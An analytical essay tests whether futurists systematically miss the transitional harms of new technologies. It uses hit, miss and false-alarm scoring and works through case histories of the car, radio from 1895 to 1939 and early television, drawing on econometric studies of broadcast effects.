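# Do futurists systematically miss the transitional harms of new technologies?

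## The claim and how it can be tested

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a new device will do, how many people will adopt it and how it will change their lives. Inventors and their backers have always done it informally. Since the Second World War it has also been a profession with its own institutes and methods, alongside the related practice of technology assessment, in which researchers study a technology's wider consequences to inform policy.

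Critics complain that forecasters describe a new machine, or the world once everybody owns one, and skip the years in which it does its damage. In its strong form, the complaint is that forecasters systematically omit transitional harms, meaning damage that arises while a technology is spreading and institutions have not yet adapted. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci comes close to this position in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the abstract for her 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. She argues that technologies that may be good in the long run are "extremely destabilizing during the transition", and that both the optimists and the doomsayers about AI are focused on other things. *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports a similar talk she gave to radiologists that December. In it, she said that people who first worried about cars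 asked whether they would spook the horses, when they should have asked about pollution, demand for fuel and the growth of suburbs.

The weaker form of the claim is that forecasters predict devices better than they predict effects. Caslon Analytics' *Forecasting*, an Australian research guide, says people have predicted specific technologies poorly and their implications worse. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), George Wise scored American predictions from that period and also found them less accurate about effects than about the technologies themselves.

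The weaker claim can be true while the strong one is false. If forecasters misjudge the benefits of new technologies as badly as the harms, they are poor at predicting social effects in general but have no particular tendency to miss harms. Most of the evidence people cite for the strong claim fits the weaker one equally well.

### The car and the traffic jam

In late 1900 Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and automobiles, predicted that the automobile would in time be "the universal means of transportation". *Car Culture* (Flink, 2010) quotes him and adds that by 1903 most people assumed the car would soon replace the horse. Pope was right, at least about the United States, which now has more registered vehicles than licensed drivers. His forecast describes the end state and leaves out the transition to it. Futures researchers have made much the same distinction. According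 to *The Field of Scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who published *The Year 2000* in 1967, reserved "scenario" for a sequence of events and used "image of the future" for a portrait of the final state.

A traffic jam is a second-order effect, meaning that it results from the widespread use of a technology rather than from what the device itself does. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov remarked in 1953 that predicting an automobile in 1880 was easy and predicting a traffic problem was very hard. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces the remark to its dated original. The Museum of American Heritage's *Horseless Carriage Days* recounts that some early enthusiasts expected cars to eliminate congestion.

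The traffic jam was also a transitional harm, because cars arrived in cities that had no means of managing them. An April 1922 article, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Highways to Heaven*, describes how cities improvised. When traffic jammed at a corner, the city put a policeman there. As the jams spread, it put policemen on more corners, and then in towers from which they controlled five or ten blocks at a time. The writer already thought this was inadequate and wanted separate rights of way for streetcars, trucks, cars and pedestrians.

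Traffic jams never went away, but they still count as a transitional harm, because the definition covers any harm that arises during a technology's spread, whether or not it later fades. Road deaths show why it is better to leave that open, since whether they faded depends on the measure. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the official American series, the death rate was highest in 1909, at 45.33 per 100 million vehicle miles. It was 24.08 in 1921 and 1.19 in 2024. But the number of people killed each year rose from 1,174 in 1909 to 55,600 in 1972, and was still 39,254 in 2024, more than thirty times the 1909 figure.

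### Who counts as a futurist

The word "futurist" here covers anyone who made a public claim about a technology's future: inventors, promoters, journalists, scholars, and survey panels, which are groups of people who all answer the same questions about the future. The source of a forecast matters a good deal. Pope had cars to sell, so it is unsurprising that his statement contains no warning about them. *Failed technology futures* (2000), a survey of past expectations about how information technology would change transport, treats sweeping early promises as a normal part of how technologies develop. The promises help bring a technology about and later give way to more modest assessments. A sample of promoters from a technology's first decade would therefore confirm the strong claim almost automatically. The claim becomes interesting only if journalists, scholars and panels, who had less to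 sell, left out the same harms.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The claim can be tested in the same way for radio, television, the internet and social media. A researcher lists the harms that occurred while the medium was spreading and looks for a forecast of each one made before it occurred. The researcher then lists the harms that people forecast but that never came. Researchers call this comparison of old predictions about a technology with what happened "retrospective technology assessment".

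Every harm then falls into one of three categories. A hit is a harm that was forecast and occurred, a miss is one that occurred but was not forecast, and a false alarm is one that was forecast but did not occur. The table applies these categories to ten years of parcel delivery by drone in an imaginary country.

| Harm | Forecast beforehand? | Occurred? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over back gardens | Yes | Yes | Hit |
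| Injuries from dropped parcels | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Collisions with airliners | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Mass unemployment among van drivers | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Theft from rooftop drop points | No | Yes | Miss |
| Lawsuits over flights across private land | Only in one law journal | Yes | Miss |
| Neighbours filmed without consent | Only as "drones will change privacy" | Yes | Miss |

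Recall is the share of actual harms that forecasters named. Five harms occurred and they named two, so recall is 40%. Precision is the share of forecast harms that occurred, which is two out of four, or 50%. Neither number means much alone, because a forecaster who predicts every conceivable disaster will have perfect recall but very low precision, and one who issues a single safe warning can have perfect precision but low recall.

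Meteorologists learned early that accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are correct, is a poor substitute for recall and precision. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 regional forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian weather researchers, lists 28 hits, 23 misses and 72 false alarms. Finley's forecasts were 96.6% accurate, but a critic at the time pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate. Finley had forecast 55% of the tornadoes that occurred (his recall), and 28% of his tornado forecasts were correct (his precision). His accuracy was high because it included the 2,680 times he correctly forecast no tornado. For technologies, nobody can count the equivalent cases, which are harms that no one predicted and that never happened. Recall and precision can still be calculated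 because they don't use that number.

False alarms can do harm too. The army stopped Finley's forecasts in 1887 because it believed that the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. False alarms are also harder to identify for technologies than for weather, because a forecast can't stop a tornado but a warning about a technology may lead regulators to prevent the harm. If no drone in the imaginary country ever hit an airliner, the reason may be that someone warned of it and the authorities kept drones away from airports. Mechanical scoring would count that warning as an error, even though it may have been the most useful one in the table.

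### Three kinds of miss

The three misses in the table count as misses for different reasons. Nobody foresaw the thefts. One lawyer foresaw the lawsuits, but the prominent forecasts left them out. Plenty of people mentioned privacy, but without a date, a size or an explanation of how the harm would happen. If a lenient scorer counts the law journal article and the vague remarks about privacy as forecasts, recall doubles to 80% and precision rises to 67%. Two careful people could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same record, so anyone judging a medium has to state which kind of miss is common in it.

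It is hard to prove that nobody predicted something, because a collection of old predictions can show only that nobody in the collection did. Robert Heinlein, another science fiction writer, wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the automobile would change American courtship, which shows only that he had not come across one. Another page from the Federal Highway Administration lists transport predictions by experts of the 1890s and concludes that none of them foresaw, "even remotely", the future of the automobile and the highway, though one of the listed predictions is that electric carriages will replace horses. In 1896, according to Vanderbilt Cup Races' *Greg O’s Garage*, an account of the first American automobile magazine, there was also plenty of speculation that motor carriages would let people live farther from city centres and raise the price of land there.

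The 1896 speculation raises a scoring problem. The writers correctly predicted the second-order effect, later called "sprawl", but saw it as purely a gain. They count as successes under the weaker claim, because they forecast an effect and not merely a device, but under the strong claim they missed the harm.

A forecast is resolvable if it has a date and enough detail for someone to judge later whether it was right. Some warnings are too vague for that. In Booth Tarkington's novel *The Magnificent Ambersons* (1918), a character says automobiles may be "a step backward for civilization" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Automobile Quotes*), and no event could show this to be wrong. Professionals also make forecasts that fall short of this standard. Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations as "very likely" by 2000, and when Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making foundation, reviewed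 their record, it first had to decide what probability the phrase stood for. It considered roughly 65% to 90%, but settled on 90% to 95% because Kahn and Wiener had put their less likely ideas on a separate list.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

A harm can go unforecast because nobody could have known about it or because nobody looked for it. In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, which presents the work of a Computing Community Consortium task force, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) assume that very few harms are deliberate and that most occur because people fail to recognise them before release. They conclude that harms often "are not foreseen, even though they were foreseeable", and call many of them "willfully unforeseen", meaning that a proper analysis would have found the problem but no one carried it out.

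They explain this by incentives and distance. Companies reward employees for writing code and for benefits close to home. Universities promote people for publications and grants, neither of which requires much thought about what could go wrong. The people who build a system are also often far removed from those it will affect, who may see the danger easily. Their examples are social media, hiring systems that reproduced sexist and racist practices, and mortgage-approval software whose makers understood its effect on lenders' profits but not on inequality. Dave Karpf's *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* gives another example of the distance problem. Apple sold AirTags, small trackers for finding lost property, which also let people follow others in secret. Karpf thinks that anyone outside a comfortable circle of men would have spotted this at once. Apple added alerts afterwards.

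However, Bliss and colleagues do not list harms and count how many someone could have foreseen, and it is easy to call a harm foreseeable after it has happened. Some of their own material also counts against their claim. They describe how MS-DOS suited the isolated single-user computers of the early 1980s and became unsafe when people connected computers to networks, but it is not obvious that its designers were wilfully ignoring anything. They also grant that some effects are hard to predict, such as people travelling more because self-driving cars use less fuel per mile.

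The three kinds of miss help define "foreseeable". If a lawyer or a neighbour described the harm beforehand, it was foreseeable, and we can ask why the prominent forecasts left it out. If nobody did, calling it foreseeable depends on a judgement made afterwards. Bliss and colleagues are also writing about the people who build technology. They may fail to foresee a harm that newspapers had already discussed, in which case the builders missed it but futurists as a whole did not.

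### Missed harms against missed benefits

A recall of 40% for harms does not by itself show that forecasters *systematically* leave harms out. Suppose that five benefits also appeared during the drones' first ten years. If the forecasters had named four of them, recall for benefits would be 80%, which would support the strong claim. If they had named only two, recall would be 40% for both, and the problem would be how they think about the transition's effects in general, both good and bad.

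There is reason to expect forecasts to miss benefits too. The physicist Harvey Brooks argued in *The Assessment of Technology* (1970) that decision-makers who pursue benefits for themselves or their own public have little incentive to consider undesirable consequences, and that for the same reasons they may pass over opportunities worth pursuing from a broader point of view. *Lack of Imagination Can Stifle Progress* collects missed opportunities of this sort. In one example, a National Academy of Sciences committee in 1940 thought the jet engine impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower.

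On a rough tally, the car tends to support the strong claim. Its advocates promised something cleaner than the horse. New York had 120,000 horses when a writer complained about them in 1908, and magazines were demanding "the banishment of the horse from American cities", according to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago*. The car did reduce the manure and give people room to live outside the city, as its advocates had promised, but they did not foresee the traffic jams. This is only one technology, though, and people tell its story so often because the miss was so large.

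Hindsight distorts which predictions get studied throughout this subject. Collections of failed predictions are full of remarks that survive because they are funny. Caslon Analytics, which publishes a long list of them, admits that the exercise is "somewhat unfair" and warns that some of the most famous are not genuine. A commenter on the forum post *Futurism’s Track Record* suggests choosing old predictions by a fixed rule before looking at how they turned out. Otherwise, only forecasters who were strikingly right or strikingly wrong get studied.

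The list of harms is no more certain than the list of forecasts, because historians and others still dispute what caused some of them. A LessWrong essay, *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring*, argues that agriculture and industry each harmed most of the people they immediately affected, and cites the rise in British urban mortality in the mid-1800s. One reader replied that large cities had been deadly since Rome and that child labour was normal long before factories, so it was unclear how much of the damage was new. The essay concedes that vaccines and modern sanitation did good from the start. Its wider list of harmful transitions came from a chatbot, which had mentioned only benefits until the essayist asked an admittedly leading question. The tally needs to be run both with and without any harm whose cause is disputed, since one such entry on a list of five can change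 recall by up to twenty percentage points.

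## Radio, 1895 to 1939: predictions and what followed

Radio began as wireless telegraphy. In 1895 the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi sent a message in Morse code over more than a kilometre, and in December 1901, in Newfoundland, he heard three faint clicks, the letter S, that his assistants were transmitting from Cornwall. For the next two decades people used wireless mainly for point-to-point messages, especially to and from ships. Broadcasting to the public grew quickly only after 1920. By 1939 nearly 80% of Americans owned a radio, according to Elon University's *1890s*, a timeline of the medium's early history. Forecasters in 1899 or 1912 therefore had to imagine broadcasting itself before they could imagine how broadcasters might use it.

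### Peace, news and a single orchestra

Scientific American suggested in January 1897 that wireless would make navigation easier and safer, which it did. A New York Times reviewer in May 1899 expected it to put all nations "upon terms of intimacy" and thought men would be "stunned by the tremendous volume of news and information". The second remark now looks like a warning about information overload, but it can't count as a forecast of harm because it doesn't say when this would happen or what damage it would do.

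The best-known prediction of peace is Marconi's own. In October 1912 he told an interviewer that the wireless era would "make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous" (Narodny 1912, *Marconi's Plans for the World*). He expected that within two generations wireless would carry all power, heat and light as well as messages, and even fertilise the fields. Governments would own the great power stations, and then the railways, ships and mills. He worked out parts of this in detail, with Niagara Falls sending out 150 million horsepower, New York State selling 80 million of it to its neighbours, and every consumer having a meter. He said almost nothing about how the world would get there, except that the change would sweep away the existing corporations. War broke out in Europe less than two years after the interview. By 1916, in *War by Electricity*, Marconi expected the next war to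 be "more scientific than this one".

Marconi did name one loss. He said the roughly $400 million invested in cable systems would be "simply thrown away" once wireless succeeded. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since he was offering to send a word for two or three cents when the cable companies charged twenty-five. Wireless hurt the cable companies badly enough that Britain merged its cable and wireless services in 1929, but the cables stayed in use.

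Predictions about radio multiplied in 1922, when American shops could not keep up with the demand for sets. The new magazine Radio Broadcast predicted that government would become "a living thing to its citizens". Popular Science Monthly (1922) reported that a senator's half-hour talk over a naval transmitter had made the results of a disarmament conference clearer than long columns of newsprint had. Another writer in Radio Broadcast (1922) argued that the fall of Rome had left "a thirty day world", that radio would make it "a one seventh of a second world", and that faster communication fostered unity among nations.

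The journalist Bruce Bliven drew the most extravagant picture that year, imagining "only one orchestra left on earth", all universities merged into one, orators in place of newspapers, and a single bedtime story told every evening from Paris. The blog post *Looking backward at the future* reproduces the passage from a New York Times round-up of old predictions. Bliven's tone is half mocking, and he may not have believed any of it. Even so, he describes only the end state and doesn't mention that musicians in every other orchestra would have lost their jobs.

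The famous prediction that "radio has no future" is too doubtful to use as evidence. Elon University attributes it to the physicist Lord Kelvin in 1897 but gives no original source, and English speakers did not commonly call the technology "radio" until about a decade later. In 1898 Kelvin visited one of Marconi's stations and insisted on paying for the messages he sent.

### The warnings

Radio Broadcast (1922) warned in the opening editorial of its first issue that people who bought radios were helpless. A telephone company maintained its lines because it wanted next year's subscription, and a phonograph company kept issuing good records because it made a profit on them. Radio owners paid nothing for programmes and had "no rights in the matter at all". Manufacturers were supplying the programmes but would profit from doing so only for a time, and performers would not work for nothing once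 the novelty had worn off. It was unclear who would pay for programmes after that.

The editors reasoned carefully about the period when radio sets were still spreading, so people at the time were capable of it. Their numerical predictions were less accurate. They expected little growth in the number of transmitting stations, and they guessed that the market would saturate at five million sets or more, a number Americans passed before the end of the decade.

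At a conference on radio in Washington in early 1922, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called it inconceivable that the country should let so great a possibility for service "be drowned in advertising chatter". The phrase appears both in Hoover's own later account of the speech, printed in American Heritage's *Radio Gets Policeman*, and in a shorter text from Radio Survivor, though the two differ in detail. Radio Broadcast reported that other delegates also stressed the undesirability of advertising on the air. *Selling Radio* (Smulyan, 1994) describes business leaders, officials and listeners all wondering in those years who would pay for broadcasting.

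Later critics worried more about power. In a 1932 talk the German playwright Bertolt Brecht complained that radio was one-way and proposed that listeners should be able to speak as well as hear. He treated as political a problem that *Radio Broadcast*'s editors had described ten years earlier as a consumer's problem, but he was proposing a reform and made no prediction that anyone could check. In *The Psychology of Radio* (1935) the American psychologists Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport discussed radio as an instrument of propaganda and a way of forming crowds out of people sitting at home. Hitler had been chancellor for two years by then, so they were largely describing a harm already in progress. The sociologist William Ogburn had meanwhile listed 150 effects of radio, and parents were worrying about what it did to children.

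### Interference and advertising

Interference began before the Washington conference met. In a 1945 broadcast quoted in the National Archives' *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (2026), Hoover recalled that by the end of 1921 sixty stations were "violently stepping on the feet of each other's wave lengths". Wilhelm's *Wanted* (1922) reported that the delegates disagreed about whether to blame the amateurs but all agreed that "the air is in a mess". One speaker thought fifteen stations could probably cover the country. By the end of 1922 there were 576 licensed broadcasters, an increase that Barnouw's *Tower in Babel* compares to the California gold rush.

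Marconi said in the 1912 interview that tuning would easily keep signals apart, and described receiving three messages from three countries at once on a single wire. But after the Titanic sank that April, he urged stricter laws on amateurs' transmissions, according to GG Archives' *Marconi & the Titanic*. He thought interference was a matter of disciplining amateurs, and did not foresee hundreds of commercial stations competing for the same few channels.

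Radio interference was worst in 1926. That April a federal court ruled that Hoover had no power to stop the Zenith company from using a frequency he had not assigned to it. Hoover then gave up assigning frequencies. About two hundred new stations went on the air within months, while existing ones raised their power or jumped to better frequencies. In many places listeners could hear little but whistles and overlapping voices. In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse licences. The commission took until late 1928 to move stations onto a workable set of frequencies. *Order Out of Chaos* (Weeks, 1952) dates the formative years of American broadcasting from the end of the wartime ban on private radio to the 1927 act.

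Interference was clearly a transitional harm, and the delegates of 1922 correctly predicted it four years before the collapse. They also asked for the power to prevent it, but Congress did not act on their forecast until the damage was severe.

A warning about advertising also proved correct, though it came late. On 13 August 1922, the New York Times' *Radio Problem Created by Advertising* complained that stations giving out the price of eggs were already spoiling concerts and lectures. Two weeks later, the New York station WEAF sold its first block of time to an outside advertiser, a property company. Hoover opposed a legal ban as censorship, but in his 1952 memoirs he still complained about "hucksters' tattle" in the middle of programmes.

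### Quack medicine and RCA shares

Hoover feared that advertisers' "chatter" would bore people, but he said nothing about advertisers making people ill. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who claimed to restore men's virility by implanting goat glands, opened a radio station in 1923. On a programme called *Medical Question Box* he read out letters from listeners he had never examined, diagnosed them on the air, and told them which of his numbered remedies to buy from druggists who shared the takings with him. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the station's licence, and Kansas revoked his medical licence. He moved to Texas and began broadcasting from a more powerful transmitter across the border in Mexico.

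None of the 1922 predictions mentions medical fraud, though forecasters could have foreseen it simply by considering how the worst newspaper advertisers would use radio. American newspapers had carried advertisements for worthless patent medicines for decades, and journalists had exposed the trade in a famous series of articles in 1905.

Shares of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the country's leading radio company, rose from $85 in early 1928 to $500 by the summer of 1929 and then fell to $20, according to Elon University. RCA had split each share into five in 1929, and the $500 is a price from before the split. After adjusting for that, investors lost about 80%. Radio shares had already led to a trial in 1913, when federal prosecutors charged the inventor Lee de Forest with using the mails to sell shares in a wireless company. They called his claim that the human voice would soon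 cross the Atlantic "absurd and deliberately misleading". The jury acquitted him, and engineers sent a voice across the Atlantic in 1915. The prosecutors were wrong about the technology but right that people would sell shares on the strength of its future. Whether RCA's fall counts as a harm of radio is debatable, since the whole stock market fell with it.

### Demagogues and dictators

In 1922, forecasters who considered radio's effect on politics expected senators to use it to explain treaties. During the 1924 presidential campaign, the magazine Radio Broadcast was more cautious. Its writer expected "curious and unanticipated results" in individual politicians' careers, because some had a radio personality and others did not. People were saying that Calvin Coolidge had one and that his opponent, John Davis, did not. The article also noted that radio would let more people share in "common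 reactions in the shape of emotion", and treated this as a logical extension of government by public opinion. The writer understood how a demagogue would use radio but saw no danger in it.

Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest near Detroit who started broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics after the Depression began. The CBS network dropped him in 1931, so he bought time from individual stations. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 27.5% of Americans said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election, which implies more than thirty million people. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 was calling him a liar and "anti-God". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Charles E. Coughlin* describes his antisemitic and pro-Nazi broadcasts. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association barred controversial subjects from sponsored programmes, and almost every station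 stopped selling him time. He was off the air by the end of 1940.

### How hills reveal the effect of a broadcast

Coughlin's large audience does not prove that his broadcasts had a large effect, because his listeners may have disliked Roosevelt already and tuned in for that reason. Stations also tend to be in or near cities, where people vote differently anyway. Ideally a researcher would assign radio reception at random, and economists have found that terrain sometimes makes reception vary almost at random.

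The strength of a signal in a given place depends on the transmitter's power, its distance, and whatever stands in between. Engineers calculate it with computer models, of which the most widely used is the Irregular Terrain Model. Crabtree and Kern (2018), in *Using Electromagnetic Signal Propagation Models for Radio and Television Broadcasts*, note that measurements on the ground have repeatedly confirmed such models' predictions. The researcher runs the calculation twice, once with the real terrain and once as if the earth were smooth. Two counties equally far from the same transmitter have the same smooth-earth signal. If a ridge lies on the way to one of them, that county's actual signal is weaker, and a ridge thirty miles away is unlikely to affect how its people vote by any other route. In simplified form the equation is:

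vote share = β × actual signal + γ × smooth-earth signal + county characteristics + state effect + error

Because the smooth-earth signal already accounts for distance and power, β reflects only the differences in signal that obstacles cause. The county characteristics include altitude and ruggedness, since living in the mountains may affect politics directly.

*Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion* (Wang 2021) applied this design to the 1936 presidential election and the 33 stations that carried Coughlin that year. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger (roughly the typical gap between a county and the average), Roosevelt's share of the vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower, and in heavily Catholic counties it was 3.4 points lower. Wang then tested whether the result was spurious. Coughlin's 1936 signal strength did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and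 1932, before he turned on Roosevelt. Signals from network stations that did not carry him had no comparable effect, so radio in general was not responsible.

The effects went beyond one election. Roosevelt's share of the vote was still about three points lower in 1940 and 1944 for each standard deviation of exposure. Cities with stronger reception in the late 1930s were about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and people in better-exposed counties bought 17% less in war bonds per head in 1944. The figures are based on radio reception because nobody recorded who listened county by county, and Wang leaves out the South, where Coughlin had no stations. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, so Coughlin did not come close to changing the result.

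In 2015 Maja Adena and four other economists published a study of Germany that used the same kind of signal calculation. It covers elections in which the Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 43.9% in March 1933. For most of that time the democratic government controlled political news on the radio and slanted it in its own favour, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his party took over the broadcasts. By the election of 5 March, radio was winning the Nazis votes. Afterwards it helped them recruit members and incited ordinary people to denounce Jews. The propaganda worked best in places where antisemitism had long been strong, and backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

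This reversal is a problem for almost every forecast of the period. People who said radio would strengthen democracy and people who feared it would serve dictators were both right about Germany, a few months apart, though the transmitters and receivers were the same. A correct forecast for Germany had to specify who would control the stations, but the predictions of 1899, 1912 and 1922 attributed radio's effects to the device itself.

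Radio may also have made a dictatorship more violent without persuading anybody. In *Transmitting Terror*, Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) compared parts of the Soviet Union between 1920 and 1940 where radio signals differed in strength because the ground conducted long waves better or worse. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with roughly 40% more political arrests and a 20% rise in the share of those arrested whom the state executed. They argue that broadcasts made it easier for the regime to coordinate and monitor its own police. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, points out that most households could hear only one station, over a wired loudspeaker. Stronger signals also made it harder to recruit secret policemen, and officers in those areas were more likely to lose their jobs. None of the forecasts described above includes anything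 like this effect.

### The score for radio

The table lists seven harms from radio's early decades. Two are clear hits, a recall of 29%. Counting the two partial hits, which are harms that someone mentioned beforehand without identifying the damage, raises recall to 57%. Without the disputed RCA crash, the figures are 33% and 67%. Both clear hits concern the quality of what listeners would hear, and both date from 1922, when people could already hear the problem. The misses concern what speakers and sellers would do to their audience.

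The forecasters' record on benefits was mixed too. They were right about safety at sea and partly right about government, since Roosevelt talked to millions of people in their homes. They were wrong about the single university and wrong that radio would bring nations closer. Most of them also underrated light entertainment, which became what people mainly wanted from radio. The false alarms were mostly about radio's rivals, but newspapers, orchestras and cables all survived.

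| Harm | Forecast beforehand? | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations drowning each other out | Yes: Hoover's conference, 1922 | Collapse of order on the US airwaves, 1926–27 | Hit |
| Advertising crowding into programmes | Yes: Hoover, 1922 | Advertisers paid for American radio and interrupted it | Hit |
| Listeners with no say over a few powerful broadcasters | In part: Radio Broadcast, 1922; Brecht, 1932 | Two companies, NBC and CBS, dominated American radio by the 1930s | Partial hit: they described the condition without saying what damage it would do |
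| Demagogues with a national audience | In part: Radio Broadcast, 1924 | Coughlin, 1930s | Partial hit: the writer expected upsets in politics and saw no danger |
| Propaganda by dictators | Only as a general complaint about one-way radio: Brecht, 1932 | Germany from 1933 | Miss: too vague, and the prominent forecasts promised peace |
| Medical fraud | No known forecast | Brinkley, from 1923 | Miss: apparently unforeseen, but foreseeable from newspaper advertising |
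| Speculation in radio shares | No known forecast of the crash | RCA, 1928–29 | Miss: apparently unforeseen, despite the 1913 trial; cause disputed |

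## Television, 1925 to 1965: predictions and what followed

Television reached the public more slowly than radio. Inventors demonstrated it in the 1920s, but American shops did not sell sets until 1938, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not license full commercial broadcasting until July 1941. The war then halted the building of stations, and fewer than 20,000 sets were in use while it lasted. Ownership grew very quickly afterwards. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) reports that 87% of American households had a set by 1960 and that they watched for an average of five and a half hours a day.

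Forecasters therefore had a long time to think about television, and they could learn from radio. By the mid-1930s they knew that advertisers paid for American broadcasting, and they knew how Coughlin and Hitler had used radio.

### What the promoters promised

*The Outlook for Television* (Dunlap, 1932) collects many early forecasts. Orrin Dunlap, radio editor of The New York Times, called television "a new weapon against hatred and fear", much as Marconi had promised that wireless would end war. His predictions about programmes were better. He thought boxing would be one of the first sports to succeed, because the ring is small and holds only two people, and that advertisers would pay for shows and demonstrate their goods in them. His sources disagreed widely on the speed of adoption. One broadcaster's statisticians expected 11 million American sets by 1942, while an engineer in Chicago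 could not imagine a million.

Dunlap also asked prominent people what television would do in their own fields. The president of Colgate University wondered whether colleges would still be necessary once anyone could watch the best lecturers at home. Lee de Forest, who in 1926 had thought home television commercially hopeless, now expected it in most well-to-do homes within ten years. He hoped viewers would pay a monthly rental and so avoid advertising. Colonel Theodore Roosevelt, the late president's son, predicted "more intelligent, more concerted action from an electorate" that could see its leaders.

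David Sarnoff, president of RCA, introduced television as a new industry at the New York World's Fair on 20 April 1939. He called it an art "which shines like a torch of hope in a troubled world" and said it was bound to affect all of society, without saying how. He was more specific that July in an article reprinted in *Pioneering in Television* (Sarnoff, 1946), a company collection of his statements. He expected more and more Americans to live in small, scattered houses and depend on television for entertainment and news, which describes the suburbs of the 1950s well. He also expected political candidates' looks to matter more, advertisers to talk less, community theatres to revive, and Americans to become the most cultured people in history.

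In the article's one real warning, Sarnoff noted that dictators had used radio to change the beliefs of whole populations quickly, and said that Americans must keep television from stirring up class, racial or religious hatred. The warning is hard to score as a forecast because the harm had already happened on radio and he presented it as something to guard against.

The promises were no more modest after the war. Thomas Hutchinson, who had managed NBC's television programmes, wrote in *Here Is Television* (1950) that television should do more for "understanding and peace on earth" than any other material force. *Confounding Machines* (Edidin, 2005), a New York Times selection of old predictions, dates the passage to the book's 1946 first edition. It also quotes Samuel Cuff, the manager of a New York station, who said in 1946 that housewives would not leave the television on all day as they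 did the radio, because they could not watch it while cooking or darning socks. Cuff was right that television demands attention, but he concluded that people would watch very little of it. They watched a great deal and gave up other things.

### What Arnheim and White foresaw

Two sceptics wrote before almost anyone owned a television. One was the German film theorist Rudolf Arnheim, who argued in his 1935 essay *A Forecast of Television*, reprinted in *Film as Art*, that people develop concepts because they need words to describe what others cannot see. If they can point a camera at something instead, they have less need to select, compare and think. He feared that viewers would mistake seeing for understanding, and that television would explain little unless a commentator described the causes of what viewers saw.

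Arnheim also predicted that television would keep people from meeting one another. He imagined the viewer as a "pathetic hermit, squatting in his room", who consumed a great deal and gave nothing back. But like television's promoters, he thought it could bring nations closer together and make citizens feel more involved in public affairs.

The American essayist E. B. White first saw a television picture in the summer of 1938, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Videoculture 1/TV* (1985). By then a US government report had already discussed the invention's social effects. In October 1938, in *One Man's Meat*, his column in Harper's, White (1938) predicted in his most famous sentence that television would prove either an "unbearable disturbance of the general peace" or a "saving radiance in the sky". The prediction is useless as a forecast because it covers both possibilities.

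The rest of the passage, reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *E.B. White, Prophetic Media Critic*, is more precise. White predicted that people would spend more of each day on distant and invented images, and that television would make them neglect "the primary and the near in favor of the secondary and the remote". He was forecasting how people would use their time and attention, whatever the programmes contained. Ten years later, in a passage quoted by ArtsJournal (2009), he added that people who could see practically everything might become "specially interested in almost nothing".

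### Comparing cities that got television early and late

The FCC issued more than a hundred licences between 1946 and 1948. It had left too little space between neighbouring markets, and stations interfered with one another, so it stopped issuing licences in September 1948 and did not resume until April 1952. Dunlap had foreseen something like this in 1932, when he warned that if the industry built on the wrong wavelengths, it would later have to scrap its transmitters and sets or put up with an inferior system.

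The freeze gave researchers something close to an experiment, because some cities waited years for television while others already had it. LSE USAPP blog's *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar* (2020) describes local labour markets that narrowly missed a launch. Suppose turnout in congressional elections falls from 45% to 41% between 1946 and 1950 in a city that got television in 1948, and from 44% to 42% in a similar city that is still waiting. Television cannot explain the two-point fall in the waiting city, so something else probably lowered turnout in both. The estimated effect of television is therefore the other two points of the first city's fall. When the waiting city gets a station in 1953, researchers can check whether its turnout drops too.

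The method, known as a staggered roll-out design, works only if the two cities would have changed in the same way without television. That is doubtful in a crude comparison, because the first cities to get stations were the largest and richest. But their signals also reached small rural counties, which lets a researcher compare counties with similar populations. In simplified form, Gentzkow's equation is:

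turnout = county effect + region-and-year effect + β × years since television arrived + county characteristics + error

The county effect removes permanent differences between places, and the region-and-year effect removes changes across a whole region at once. β is then the change in turnout for each additional year of television. Gentzkow also let trends differ between, for example, rich and poor counties.

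### Turnout

Using election returns from 3,081 counties, Gentzkow found that television reduced turnout in off-year elections, when Americans choose a Congress but no president, by about 2% per decade after it arrived. He estimated that this explains half the fall in off-year turnout since the 1950s. The effect in presidential years was smaller. It explained about a quarter of the decline and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

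His explanation is that television displaced better sources of political news. People read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio once they had television. In a national survey from 1952, the last year of the freeze, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. The off-year effect was also larger where one television market covered many congressional districts, as one would expect if stations had less time for each race. The survey answers did not show the same pattern, however, so this part of the explanation is less certain.

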